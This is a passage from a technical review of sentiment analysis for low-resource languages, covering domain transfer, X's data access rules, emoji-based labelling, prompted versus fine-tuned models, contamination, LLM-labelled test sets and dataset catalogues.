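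*Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (Somani, Babare and colleagues, October 2026) used this corpus to study how well models handle domains they have not seen. The table gives the accuracy of MahaBERT, a model pretrained on Marathi text, after fine-tuning on one domain. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Trained on | Film reviews | Political tweets | General tweets | Subtitles |
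|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | **78.5** | 73.3 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| Political tweets | 62.9 | **84.9** | 69.9 | 60.6 |
| General tweets | 67.1 | 70.4 | **78.8** | 67.7 |
| Subtitles | 70.3 | 75.2 | 72.8 | **79.1** |

The four scores in bold, where the training and test texts come from the same domain, average 80.3. The other twelve average 68.2. Models trained on a different domain score between 6.0 points (trained on subtitles, tested on general tweets) and 18.5 points (trained on political tweets, tested on subtitles) lower than a model trained on the test domain. A study that had only the political tweets would have reported 84.9, the highest score in the table, without finding that the same model had the lowest average on the other three domains.

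Training on data from the same platform did not help much. On general tweets, the model trained on machine-translated subtitles from an American sitcom scored 72.8, while the one trained on political tweets scored 69.9. On political tweets, the subtitle model scored 75.2 and the general-tweet model 70.4. The subtitle model may have done better because annotators labelled very short subtitles by their words alone, ignoring the context, which may have taught the model the usual sentiment of common words.

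Somani and colleagues then trained models on every combination of two or three domains. The table shows their average results, and the last row gives the results of a model that Pingle and colleagues trained on all four domains.

| Domains in training | Training texts | Average accuracy, domains in training | Average accuracy, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 12,000 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| 2 | about 24,000 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
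| 3 | about 36,000 | 80.7 | 74.2 |
| 4 | about 48,000 | 79.7 | – |

Adding a second domain to the training data raises accuracy on unseen text by 6 points. Somani and colleagues report that a third adds around 2% for some domains, but on average it adds nothing. With the third domain, accuracy rises by 0.9 points on unseen film reviews and falls by 1.0 on unseen subtitles. Even with three training domains, the models remain about 6 points below those trained on the domain being tested.

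Somani and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but every added domain also brought another 12,000 training texts, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Comparing a model trained on 6,000 texts from each of two domains with one trained on 12,000 texts from a single domain would separate them. The result would help a team that can afford 12,000 labels decide whether to spend all its money on tweets.

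The 6 points should be treated as approximate for two further reasons. First, all 16 single-domain scores match those in the 2023 paper to two decimal places. Repeated training rarely gives identical results, so Somani and colleagues probably reused the old scores, and any difference between the two training set-ups also affects the comparison. Second, the model trained on film reviews and general tweets oddly scored 78.9 on subtitles, which it had never seen, and only 75.9 on general tweets, which it had. The two figures may have been swapped in the paper, but correcting this would lower the two-domain average only to 73.9.

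The four-domain model is the most useful result for somebody building a system. It scores 79.7 on average, against 80.3 for four separate single-domain models, so one model can serve all four domains with little loss in score, provided that there is labelled text from each domain and the domain of each text is recorded. Pingle and colleagues point out that HindiMD, a corpus of 9,090 Hindi tweets on several subjects, does not separate its domains, which limits its use for this kind of experiment.

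### From Nigerian tweets to film reviews

In *NollySenti*, Shode, Adelani and colleagues (2023) took models trained on the *NaijaSenti* tweets and tested them on reviews of films from Nollywood, Nigeria's film industry. They found no reviews in Hausa, Igbo, Pidgin or Yorùbá online, so they collected 1,900 in English from sites such as IMDB and Letterboxd. They labelled each review by the reviewer's own rating, counting 0 to 4 as negative and 7 to 10 as positive. Professional translators translated 1,010 of the reviews into each of the four languages, for $450 per language, and another 490 into Yorùbá only. Each language has a test set of 500 reviews, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50%.

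The table gives the accuracy of AfriBERTa-large on the same test reviews after fine-tuning on different data. The model was pretrained on 11 African languages.

| Training data | Hausa | Igbo | Pidgin | Yorùbá | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the same language (12,000–19,000) | 76.7 | 78.4 | 74.1 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| English IMDB reviews (25,000) | 71.3 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 66.4 | 73.2 |
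| English Nollywood reviews (1,300) | 80.2 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Nollywood reviews, machine-translated (410) | 84.0 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Nollywood reviews, machine-translated (1,300) | 88.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| The same, plus the English originals | 89.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| IMDB reviews, machine-translated (25,000) | 86.8 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Nollywood reviews, translated by people (410, or 900 for Yorùbá) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 88.7 |

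(The paper gives the average for the machine-translated IMDB reviews as 83.0, but its four scores average 84.9.)

Training on thousands of labelled tweets gave an average of 73.8, while training on a few hundred translated reviews gave 88.7. If Yorùbá had also had 410 reviews, the average would still be about 87.5. A tweet model is clearly better than nothing, but a team classifying film reviews would have done better to label a few hundred of them than to use the whole tweet corpus.

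Training on English reviews of Nigerian films also worked better on average than training on tweets in the right language, 79.5 to 73.8. Most of that gap comes from Pidgin, whose vocabulary is largely English (12.1 points), and Yorùbá (6.8 points). The advantage was 3.5 points in Hausa and 0.5 in Igbo, and a 0.5-point difference is far too small to mean anything on 500 reviews. The 25,000 IMDB reviews did worse than the 1,300 reviews of Nigerian films. Shode and colleagues attribute this to differences in writing style, dialect and names between reviews of Hollywood and Nollywood films, so even "film reviews" may be too broad a domain.

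Machine translation recovered most of the remaining loss, although the translations were poor. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation, was 13.6 for Hausa and only 3.5 for Yorùbá. In one Yorùbá translation, "Funny Funny Funny" and the recommendation after it became a meaningless string based on the word for "song". But native speakers who read 100 translations per language judged that 89.5% to 96% kept the sentiment of the original, and a classifier with two labels needs little more than that. The method needs suitable English text to translate, which exists for films but may not for messages to Nigerian clinics.

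An earlier corpus by some of the same researchers gives the same ranking for Yorùbá. In *YOSM* (Shode, Adelani and Feldman, 2022), AfriBERTa reached an F1 score of 69.8 when trained on 800 reviews in the original English, 77.1 on Google's translations of them and 87.2 on human translations.

### Translated tests and a missing label

Every *NollySenti* test review is a translation from English, so the test measures how well a model classifies translated Yorùbá, which may differ from what a Yorùbá speaker would write about a film. Translators tend to keep the order and images of the original. The *NollySenti* translators also seem to have used tone marks, since Shode and colleagues mention the marks as a way to tell their translators' work from Google's. The *NaijaSenti* team found that many people leave these marks out on Twitter, so the same Yorùbá word is often spelled differently in the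 tweets and the reviews. This may partly explain why the Yorùbá tweet model scored lowest, at 66.0. The translations probably also favour models trained on English or machine-translated reviews, since those reviews share the test's style and sources.

The rating cut-offs also make the test easier because they exclude reviews with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to classify. All the scores in the table would probably be lower on unfiltered reviews.

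The tweets have three labels and the reviews only two, and neither the paper nor the notes published with its code explain how Shode and colleagues matched them. The models probably learned all three labels, because Shode and colleagues report training sets of 12,000–19,000 tweets. The *NaijaSenti* training sets contain between 12,930 tweets (Igbo) and 18,989 (Hausa) when neutral tweets are included. Without neutral tweets, the Igbo set would have only about 5,500.

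If a model answered "neutral" for some reviews, Shode and colleagues may have counted those answers as errors or taken whichever of the other two labels the model scored higher. If they counted them as errors, part of the 15-point loss comes from the mismatched labels rather than the change of source. The loss should then be greatest for Igbo, where 57% of the tweets are neutral, and least for Pidgin, where 12% are. But the Igbo model scored 78.4 and the Pidgin model 74.1. This suggests that the mismatch did not matter much, though the evidence is weak because the languages differ in many other ways.

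### A small sample from the new source

The *NollySenti* results suggest that a little text from the right source helps a lot. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), a study of Bangla reviews, tested this by moving a sentiment model to new domains. With 50 labelled texts from the new domain, F1 rose by 2.5 to 3.8 points. The study recommends 500 to 1,000 texts to get close to the best achievable result. News, where the original model had done worst, gained the most.

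Many teams can label enough texts from a new source to adapt a model. The Setswana annotators labelled 500 tweets in one batch. A team that labels 500 texts also has to hold some back to test whether the adaptation worked, and a test on 200 texts has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

### Separating the dataset from the language

In *NollySenti*, changing the source of the training data lowered scores more than changing its language. Compared with training on human-translated reviews, training on tweets in the target language lowered scores by an average of 14.9 points, and training on English reviews of the same kind of film lowered them by 9.2.

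Muhammad and colleagues found a much larger loss when they trained AfriBERTa on English tweets and tested it on the *NaijaSenti* tweets. The model's weighted F1 averaged 49.9, compared with 78.3 when it was trained on tweets in the language it was tested on. The English tweets came from a different project with its own search terms and annotators, so the 28-point loss cannot be attributed to language alone.

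Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, propose a way to divide such a loss. Their task is deciding whether a post is offensive. They trained mBERT on OLID, an English dataset of about 13,000 tweets, and tested it, without further training, on MLMA, a different collection of tweets in English, French and Arabic. Where S is the macro-F1 score, the total loss for language L is

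Δtotal(L) = S(OLID) − S(MLMA in L)

For English, the language is the same in training and testing, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole loss as the dataset effect:

Δdataset = Δtotal(English)

The remaining loss in French or Arabic is the language effect:

Δlanguage(L) = Δtotal(L) − Δdataset

The model scored 79.5 on OLID's own test set. The last two columns of the table give the score of a system that always predicts the same label, calculated from the label shares in each test set.

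| MLMA test set | Macro-F1 | Total loss | Dataset effect | Language effect | Always "offensive" | Always "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.1 | 36.4 | 36.4 | – | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| French | 36.6 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 6.5 | 44.3 | 16.9 |
| Arabic | 25.4 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 17.7 | 42.1 | 21.4 |

The dataset effect accounts for most of the loss in both languages. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets and their labelling standards matter more than the language. Both datasets consist of tweets, so most of the loss occurred without any change of platform.

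The dataset effect combines all three differences between sources, in topic, label proportions and the definition of offensiveness. MLMA's creators searched for words that name social groups, so its posts cover different topics from OLID's. About two in three OLID posts are not offensive, compared with only 11.8% of the English posts in MLMA. The two datasets also define offensiveness differently, so Ren and colleagues had to convert one set of labels into the other. The dataset effect depends on their conversion, which counted an MLMA post as offensive unless annotators had marked it simply as normal. A post marked only "fearful" therefore became offensive.

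The subtraction also assumes that the dataset effect is the same size in every language. This is doubtful, because the share of posts that are not offensive rises from 11.8% in English to 20.4% in French and 27.3% in Arabic, and macro-F1 depends on those shares. In all three languages, the model did worse than a system that labels every post offensive. In Arabic, it scored only 4 points above a system that labels no post offensive, which suggests it recognised very little. Scores this low leave little room for a language effect to show, so 17.7 may be an underestimate.

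Ren and colleagues also argue that the balance of labels, rather than how closely related the languages are, determines how well a model adapts. After further training that included MLMA texts, performance improved most on Arabic and least on English, matching the order of their label balance. But Arabic also started lowest and so had the most room to improve, and three languages are too few to tell these explanations apart.

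Ren and colleagues tried to repair the loss by fine-tuning on 500 MLMA posts in the target language, which raised the French score from 36.6 to 60.8 and the Arabic score from 25.4 to 68.4. The same training lowered the model's score on OLID from 79.5 to 53.0 after the French posts and to 65.5 after the Arabic ones. When they mixed OLID texts into the further training, the OLID score fell by only 3.2 to 4.1 points. A ministry that adapts its tweet model to clinic messages but still wants to use it for tweets should therefore keep some tweets in the training data and test it on both kinds of text.

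The method is easy to apply to sentiment, but it needs a second labelled dataset in the training language, made in the same way as the one in the target language. Most single-source corpora in low-resource languages lack such a dataset, but *NollySenti* has one because its test set contains the same reviews in English and in translation.

### Depending on the platform's permission

Twitter became the usual source of sentiment corpora partly because it gave researchers easy access. Muhammad and colleagues collected the *NaijaSenti* tweets through its Academic API, which let university researchers search both new and old tweets. Before 2023, researchers had broad free access, according to *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026*, a commercial guide. In 2023 the company, now called X, overhauled its access programmes and prices. The flat-rate plans that followed cost $200 or $5,000, according to Duong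 (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, rates access to users' posts on X as "limited" in its *X/Twitter* and names cost as the main constraint.

X now charges for each item. Its July 2026 price list charged $0.005 to read a post, and by November X had capped pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. At $0.005 each, the 3,565 tweets in the Setswana corpus would cost about $18, and a collection the size of *AfriSenti* about $550. Building a corpus costs more than this because searches for low-resource languages return many tweets in other languages, which the team also pays for. If it discarded nine tweets in ten, a corpus the size of *AfriSenti* would cost $5,500. That is a large sum for many university groups, but well below what the flat-rate plans could cost over a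 year.

X's rules may be a greater obstacle than its prices. Its *Restricted use cases* page bans using X content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model", except for Grok, the model built into X. A short list in X's *Developer Agreement* pages goes further and prohibits training any machine-learning model on X data, again except for Grok. The broader rule forbids fine-tuning a model on labelled tweets. The narrower one does too if a small model such as mBERT counts as a foundation model. X accepts academic research on trends in public conversation, which may cover analysing tweets but does not clearly cover training a classifier on them.

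Scraping, which downloads posts without using X's official interface, is no longer a safe alternative. Pingle and colleagues gathered their general Marathi tweets this way, but X now permanently suspends those who scrape. X can also revoke the licence it grants to paying users, so a team could lose access halfway through a project.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers separate access to platform data, and X exempts them from its ordinary rules on sharing. This access is meant for studying risks within the EU, so it is unlikely to help a team that wants to collect Setswana tweets for a sentiment corpus.

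### Corpora released as identifiers

X's *Developer Policy* allows downloadable datasets to contain only post and user IDs, with limited exceptions. Anyone who wants the text has to request each post from X by its ID, a step called rehydration. The exceptions are hard to rely on because X's own pages give conflicting rules. The policy lets a developer give each person up to 500 full posts a day, while the *Restricted use cases* page sets the limit at 50,000 and bans public release. The policy requires academics to have X's written approval to share IDs, except for peer review or validation, but the other page lets them share an unlimited number for non-commercial research. The rules under Twitter also allowed unlimited sharing, according to Transparency Certified's *Twitter* page.

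A corpus released as tweet IDs shrinks over time. When a user deletes a tweet or makes an account private, or when X suspends the account, the ID remains in the corpus but the text is gone. The corpus makers cannot restore the text from their own files, because X's policy requires anyone who stores posts to delete those that have disappeared from X.

When tweets become unavailable, scores from different downloads of a test set stop being comparable. If one team downloads the set in 2023 and another in 2026, they test on different tweets, and a gap of 2 points between their systems could come from the missing tweets. Scores on the smaller set are also less precise. If the Xitsonga test set lost a fifth of its 255 tweets, the margin of error on a score of 53.8 would grow from 6.1 points to 6.8.

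Tweets are unlikely to disappear at random. People probably delete angry or embarrassing tweets more often than news, and suspensions remove abusive accounts, so the negative class may shrink fastest. That would change the proportion of each label and remove some of the most strongly worded examples, much as the Algerian team did by hand when it deleted offensive tweets. The size of this effect will vary by corpus, and a team can measure it by rehydrating its corpus and counting the missing tweets under each label.

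Rehydration also costs money. At X's July 2026 price, downloading 1.6 million tweets, the size of the European corpus that Mozetič and colleagues studied, would cost about $8,000. A student checking a published result would have to pay for text that the original team had already collected.

There is a good argument for the deletion rule, since somebody who deletes a tweet presumably does not want strangers to keep studying it. Publishing the full text makes results easier to reproduce but takes away the writer's choice to withdraw a tweet. Using sources whose owners agree to release avoids much of this conflict. The Nigerian film-review site Cinemapointer gave Shode and colleagues permission to use its reviews, and *NollySenti* is available as full text under an open licence.

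## Automatic labels and large language models as substitutes for labelled data

Most of the corpora described so far needed native speakers to read thousands of texts. Researchers have tried to avoid this by taking the label from something the writer already put in the text, such as an emoji, or, more recently, by having a large language model label the texts.

### Labels from emojis

In distant supervision, a rule derives each label from an indirect signal, with no annotator involved. Mabokela, Schlippe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision*, tested one such rule on 7,000 tweets each in English, Sepedi and Setswana. The tweets came from *SAfriSenti*, a South African corpus whose existing labels served as the answers. The rule works like this:

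1. The researchers list emojis that signal each class. They chose 12 negative, 10 neutral and 12 positive ones.
2. A program gives each tweet the class with the most emojis in it. If classes tie, the tweet gets no label at this step.
3. The program collects the words of the tweets in each class and deletes every word that occurs in more than one class.
4. It gives each remaining tweet the class whose word list covers the most words in the tweet.

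| Language | Tweets labelled by emoji | Accuracy, emoji step | Accuracy, word step | Accuracy, all tweets | Share of the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 68.7 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 49.3 |
| Sepedi | 84% | 69.5 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 50.0 |
| Setswana | 46% | 66.1 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 46.1 |

The rule scores 17 to 19 points higher than a system that always gives the most common label. Mabokela and colleagues conclude that annotators would have to change only 31% to 37% of the labels. This probably saves less work than those figures suggest, because nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong and annotators still have to read every tweet. A label that is already filled in may also sway them.

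Even the emoji step is wrong for about three tweets in ten. A laughing face after a minister's promise is usually mockery, and a crying face can mean helpless laughter. In the word step, a single negative tweet containing "good" is enough to delete it from the lists, and a word that common will almost certainly appear in one ("good luck with that"). The remaining words are likely to be rare ones and names.

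Like a lexicon search, the rule has no basis for labelling a complaint that contains no listed word or emoji. Letters and formal messages rarely contain emojis, so the method does not transfer well to other sources.

Noisy labels like these may be useful for training, but they make a poor test set because a system that only applied the emoji rule would score 100%.

### Labels from written instructions

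A large language model can label a text by following written instructions, called a prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt describes the task, names the labels and includes the text. In few-shot use, it also includes a few labelled examples, which can show how the annotators distinguished, for example, neutral from negative texts. Unlike fine-tuning, neither method changes the model's parameters.

In May 2026, Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the two approaches on their Setswana tweets. They reported that fine-tuning raised the scores of three open multilingual models by 29 to 43 macro-F1 points. The upper figure overstates the benefit, because before fine-tuning two of the models scored well below the roughly 20 points that a system gets by always answering "neutral". Measured from 20, the gains are about 29 to 34 points.

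The prompted models did better still. GPT-5 scored 56.8 with no examples and 62.2 with six (two for each label). Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.1 and 57.2, respectively. The best fine-tuned model, AfroXLMR-base, scored 53.6 after training on about 2,760 tweets.

The test set has only about 345 tweets, so the size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain. Its accuracy was 62.5%, against 56.7% for AfroXLMR-base, a difference of about 20 tweets. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if the tweets that one model got right and the other got wrong make up less than 30% of the test set, which is plausible but not certain. With the six examples, GPT-5 classified about 17 more tweets correctly, but Abdulmumin and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

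### Prompted against fine-tuned models

Four other studies made similar comparisons. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) used Turkish shopping reviews, and *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) used Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) used tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists, and *SAINT* (Yimam, Belay and colleagues, 2026) used online comments in Amharic, Hausa, English and German. Turkish has more resources than the other languages in the table.

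| Language | Date | Best prompted model | Score | Best fine-tuned model | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | May 2026 | GPT-5, 6 examples | 62.2 | AfroXLMR-base | 53.6 | Macro-F1 |
| Turkish | June 2026 | Qwen3-32B, no examples | 77.3 | BERTurk | 83.7 | Accuracy |
| Bangla | September 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, 7 examples | 75.0 | Gemma-4B | 77.6 | Macro-F1 |
| Nepali | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 89.6 | NepBERTa | 87.7 | Macro-F1 |
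| Amharic | 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, 3 examples | 79.8 | AfroXLMR-Social | 90.8 | Weighted F1 |
| Hausa | 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 66.7 | AfroXLMR-Social | 93.0 | Weighted F1 |

Prompting performed best in the two studies that used the largest commercial models. The other studies used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so the 26-point gap in Hausa is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

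The Hausa result is also odd because BERT-base, a model pretrained on English, scored 89.2 after Yimam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,127 Hausa comments. Since the model started with almost no Hausa, it probably picked up words, topics or habits peculiar to this corpus rather than a good understanding of the language. Each language had one annotator, whose work team members checked, so a fine-tuned model could also learn that annotator's habits, which a prompted model had little chance to do.

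In English and German, the prompted models came out ahead in *SAINT*. (The English and German columns appear to be swapped in part of the published results, but the prompted models lead either way.)

Many of the prompted models' errors concern the neutral label. In the Turkish study, BERTurk found 61% of the neutral reviews and Qwen3-32B found 31%, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70% of them positive. When Karakaş and Şimşek removed the neutral reviews, Qwen3-32B scored 90.8% and BERTurk 90.4%. One review labelled neutral advises buying a larger size because the garment is tight, and calls the quality average. Another team might well have labelled it negative. A model trained on thousands of reviews learns how these annotators applied the labels, but a prompted model has only the prompt's explanation to go on.

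In Nepali, Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 1.9 points over NepBERTa is not significant on 479 test sentences. Its lead is clearer on a five-point scale, where it scored 83.8 and the best fine-tuned model scored 73.4. The training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators called strongly negative, too few for a fine-tuned model to learn the class. Smaller prompted models did worse, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 79.0 on three classes. But fine-tuning did not need much data, since NepBERTa reached 83.3 after training on 224 sentences.

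The Bangla study is the clearest example of how much a large training set helps. Fourteen annotators and ten senior validators spent about eight months labelling roughly 200,000 comments. Gemma-4B, fine-tuned on about 140,000 of them, was 2.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini given seven examples. Even that advantage may not last into the next crisis, because F1 fell by 19 to 28 points when Alim and colleagues trained models on earlier phases of the uprising and tested them on later ones.

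### Why the test set still needs people

A strong general model therefore removes much of the need for training examples. But researchers could measure how well each model did only because people had labelled the test texts, and the results would have been hard to predict. In *SAINT*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 73.2 on Amharic and 46.0 on Hausa, although Yimam and colleagues class Hausa as the better-resourced language. Giving Qwen3-32B three examples raised its Hausa score from 41.0 to 66.6 but barely changed its Amharic score.

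*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech and found that small changes to the instructions strongly affected the models' labels. A team that tries several prompts therefore needs a development set as well as a test set.

The direction of the mistakes also varies. The models in the Turkish study tended to label neutral texts as positive, while those in the Bangla study tended to label them as negative and often missed sarcasm. A ministry that used models like those in the Bangla study to count complaints would count too many. It could correct the count only if it had measured the error rate on texts labelled by people.

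Prompting a model leaves the training tweets free for testing, so Abdulmumin and colleagues could have tested GPT-5 on all 3,454 labelled Setswana tweets except the six used as examples. This would have cut the margin of error on its accuracy from about 5 points to 1.6. Baral and colleagues did score their prompted models on all 3,189 Nepali sentences, and the three-class scores changed by at most 2.6 points.

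### How closely model labels match native speakers'

Claude Opus 5.5 matched the Nepali gold labels on 89% of the test sentences, but these were the easier ones. Two native speakers labelled every sentence independently, and Baral and colleagues kept only those on which both chose the same class. The annotators agreed on 65.5% of the sentences that neither marked "don't know". The score does not measure the model's performance on the remaining third, where they disagreed.

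In Bangla, pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.73, while GPT-4o-mini, given seven examples, agreed with the gold labels at 0.55. The model's reported accuracy of 76% implies a kappa of roughly 0.6, so the published figure may be slightly too low. By either figure, the model was a less reliable annotator than a trained student who had lived through the events.

Careful human annotators can also disagree. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied a detailed scheme for labelling evaluative language in English and found agreement too low for either human or machine labels to serve as training data. It recommends checking a model against trained annotators for each new task.

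### Test texts in the training data

A prompted model's score can also be too high if its training data included the test set, a problem called contamination. Developers copy training text from sites that host public corpora, sometimes with their labels. A model that had memorised the labels of a tenth of a test set and got 60% of the rest right would score 64%, and that four-point gain is about as large as many of the gaps between models in this field.

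Sentiment data from *AfriSenti* and from *NusaX*, an Indonesian corpus, is already in the Aya Collection, which turns existing datasets into instructions and answers for training multilingual models (*Aya Dataset*, 2024). *Aya Model* (2024) filtered the collection to keep evaluation data out of its own training. Other developers can use the collection without filtering it, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether they filtered it.

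*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tests nine multilingual datasets and seven recent models for contamination. In its main method, another model writes nine paraphrases of each test item. A model that does significantly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases has probably seen the original during training. The method flagged 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, an older paraphrase test, and 21% for AfriMGSM, a set of mathematics problems in African languages. For most of the newer datasets, it flagged under 3%.

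None of these datasets tests sentiment, so the evidence for sentiment corpora is indirect. The method is also weakest in low-resource languages, because models find it harder to write faithful paraphrases in them, and poor paraphrases make the comparison noisy. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that a low contamination rate in such a language may only mean that the method failed to detect contamination. Developers' own reports rarely help, since 87% of the 23 model releases in the audit included no contamination analysis.

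Translating a test does not remove the risk of contamination, since earlier work that Uppadhyay and colleagues cite found that models trained on the English version also scored too high on the translations. The translated film reviews in *NollySenti* may carry this risk, because the English originals came from public sites that show each review beside its rating.

The surest protection against memorised labels is a test set with new labels that the team has not yet published. The tweets may still be in a model's training data, but the model cannot have memorised labels that did not exist when it was trained. Once the corpus is public, later models may be trained on its labels.

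### When models label the test set

The other risk is using a model's labels as the correct answers when testing models. Several recent projects come close to doing this. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which studies how to make a model write positive or negative text, used GPT-4.1 to judge the sentiment of the results. If GPT-4.1 misreads an idiom, the study counts a success as a failure or the reverse.

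Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the effect of using language models to check a grammar benchmark. Each test item is a pair of sentences, one intended to be acceptable and the other not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. Native speakers normally check the pairs first. Tang and Qu had three commercial models check them and compared the models with human judges.

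When the models chose the better sentence of each English pair, they agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five other judges did. But most pairs have nothing wrong with them. Where at least half the judges had preferred the supposedly unacceptable sentence, the models caught the problem in only 9% to 20% of cases, while a single human judge caught it in 47%.

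The models also rejected good pairs, and not at random. Tang and Qu tested ten other models on pairs that people had accepted but a filter based on Gemini 3.8 Flash had rejected. The ten models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the ones the filter kept. Deleting everything the filter rejected raised their average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filter mainly distorted their scores.

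This may also happen with sentiment, though the experiment did not test it. A model would score higher for misclassifying a tweet in the same way as the labelling model, just as it would for repeating a mistake that human annotators share.

Models can influence a test set even when people do most of the labelling. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 voted on the sentiment labels that the human coders had disputed. The same three models then matched the finished labels better than any open model did, and the researchers acknowledge that the voting gave them an advantage. The researchers therefore evaluated GPT-5.2's sentiment labels only on posts where both coders had agreed, which avoids the circularity but leaves out the posts that were harder to label. Its kappa on the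 agreed posts was 0.80.

Some teams also have models write the test texts. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a hate speech test for Southeast Asian languages, native speakers checked 100 model-written examples in each of four languages. The examples scored 0.74 out of 1 for carrying the intended sentiment, compared with 0.90 for examples built from templates, so without the check roughly a quarter of them might have entered the test with the wrong sentiment. A sentiment team can run a similar check by having native speakers label a few hundred randomly chosen texts without seeing the model's labels.

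## What goes missing when datasets are undocumented

If a team does not record how it built a dataset, other people may get little use from it, even if the team collected texts from several sources and paid native speakers to label them. Researchers elsewhere may never find the dataset. Those who do may be unable to judge its labels, or may use it for something it cannot support. Several audits have measured how often such records are missing, but mostly for NLP or machine learning as a whole, so they give only indirect evidence about sentiment corpora in low-resource languages.

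### Datasets per million speakers

Researchers often judge how well resourced a language is by counting its entries in a catalogue. Tan and Duan started from two. Authors themselves fill in the LRE Map, mainly when they submit papers to conferences on language resources. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) is an institution that curates its own catalogue and distributes the datasets in it, some of them for a fee. To compare languages of different sizes, Tan and Duan defined the Resource Density Index (RDI), the number of datasets per million speakers:

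RDI = datasets / (speakers / 1,000,000)

The measure is the number of datasets per million speakers, calculated separately for each catalogue and then averaged. Hausa has 12 datasets in the LRE Map and 2 in the LDC, and the source used for the calculation gives it 94.4 million speakers. The two values are 12 / 94.4 = 0.13 and 2 / 94.4 = 0.02, and their average is 0.07.

The two catalogues together list up to 14 Hausa datasets, or about 1.5 per ten million speakers, but the index averages their counts, so a dataset listed in only one counts as half. Tan and Duan chose this deliberately low baseline because they could not reliably match entries across the catalogues. On this baseline, 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages have an RDI of zero and another 23 fall between zero and 0.1.

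### Datasets that research papers mention

For those 141 languages, Tan and Duan looked for datasets in the research literature instead:

1. They took up to 400 papers per language from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, choosing papers that mention the language together with a word such as "corpus" or "dataset".
2. They collected the passages in which these papers cite other work, and those in which other papers cite them.
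3. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, decided from each passage whether the cited work was a dataset in that language.
4. Annotators checked every dataset the model had proposed and merged duplicates.

The model proposed 812 mentions. The annotators rejected 145 of them, mostly because the passage gave too little evidence, and removed 58 duplicates and minor variants. That left 609 datasets in 53 languages, 35 of which had no entry in either catalogue.

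| Language | Speakers (millions) | LRE Map | LDC | Average RDI, catalogues | Citation search | RDI, citation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 1.90 |
| Marathi | 99.3 | 14 | 0 | 0.07 | 41 | 0.41 |
| Swahili | 87.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 19 | 0.22 |
| Yorùbá | 49.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Hausa | 94.4 | 12 | 2 | 0.07 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 120.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.13 |
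| Min Nan Chinese | 45.8 | 0 | 7 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.04 |

Setswana changes most, from no datasets in the LDC's list to 26 in the search. For Min Nan Chinese, Cebuano and Northern Kurdish, the search found fewer datasets than the LDC lists, so the search is incomplete too. Tan and Duan call their count a lower bound because they started by reading at most 400 papers per language, nearly all in English. While checking the results, they found important Indonesian datasets that researchers had first described in Indonesian.

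In these results, "scarcity" covers several different problems. The search found no datasets for 88 of the 141 languages, which is consistent with a real shortage, although papers written in other languages might reveal some. For the other 53, people had made datasets that the catalogues missed. Some of these datasets are also hard to obtain. An annotator who followed the links found that 356 of the 609 were openly available. The other 253 (42%) had no working link or had restricted access, which here includes paid distribution by the LDC.

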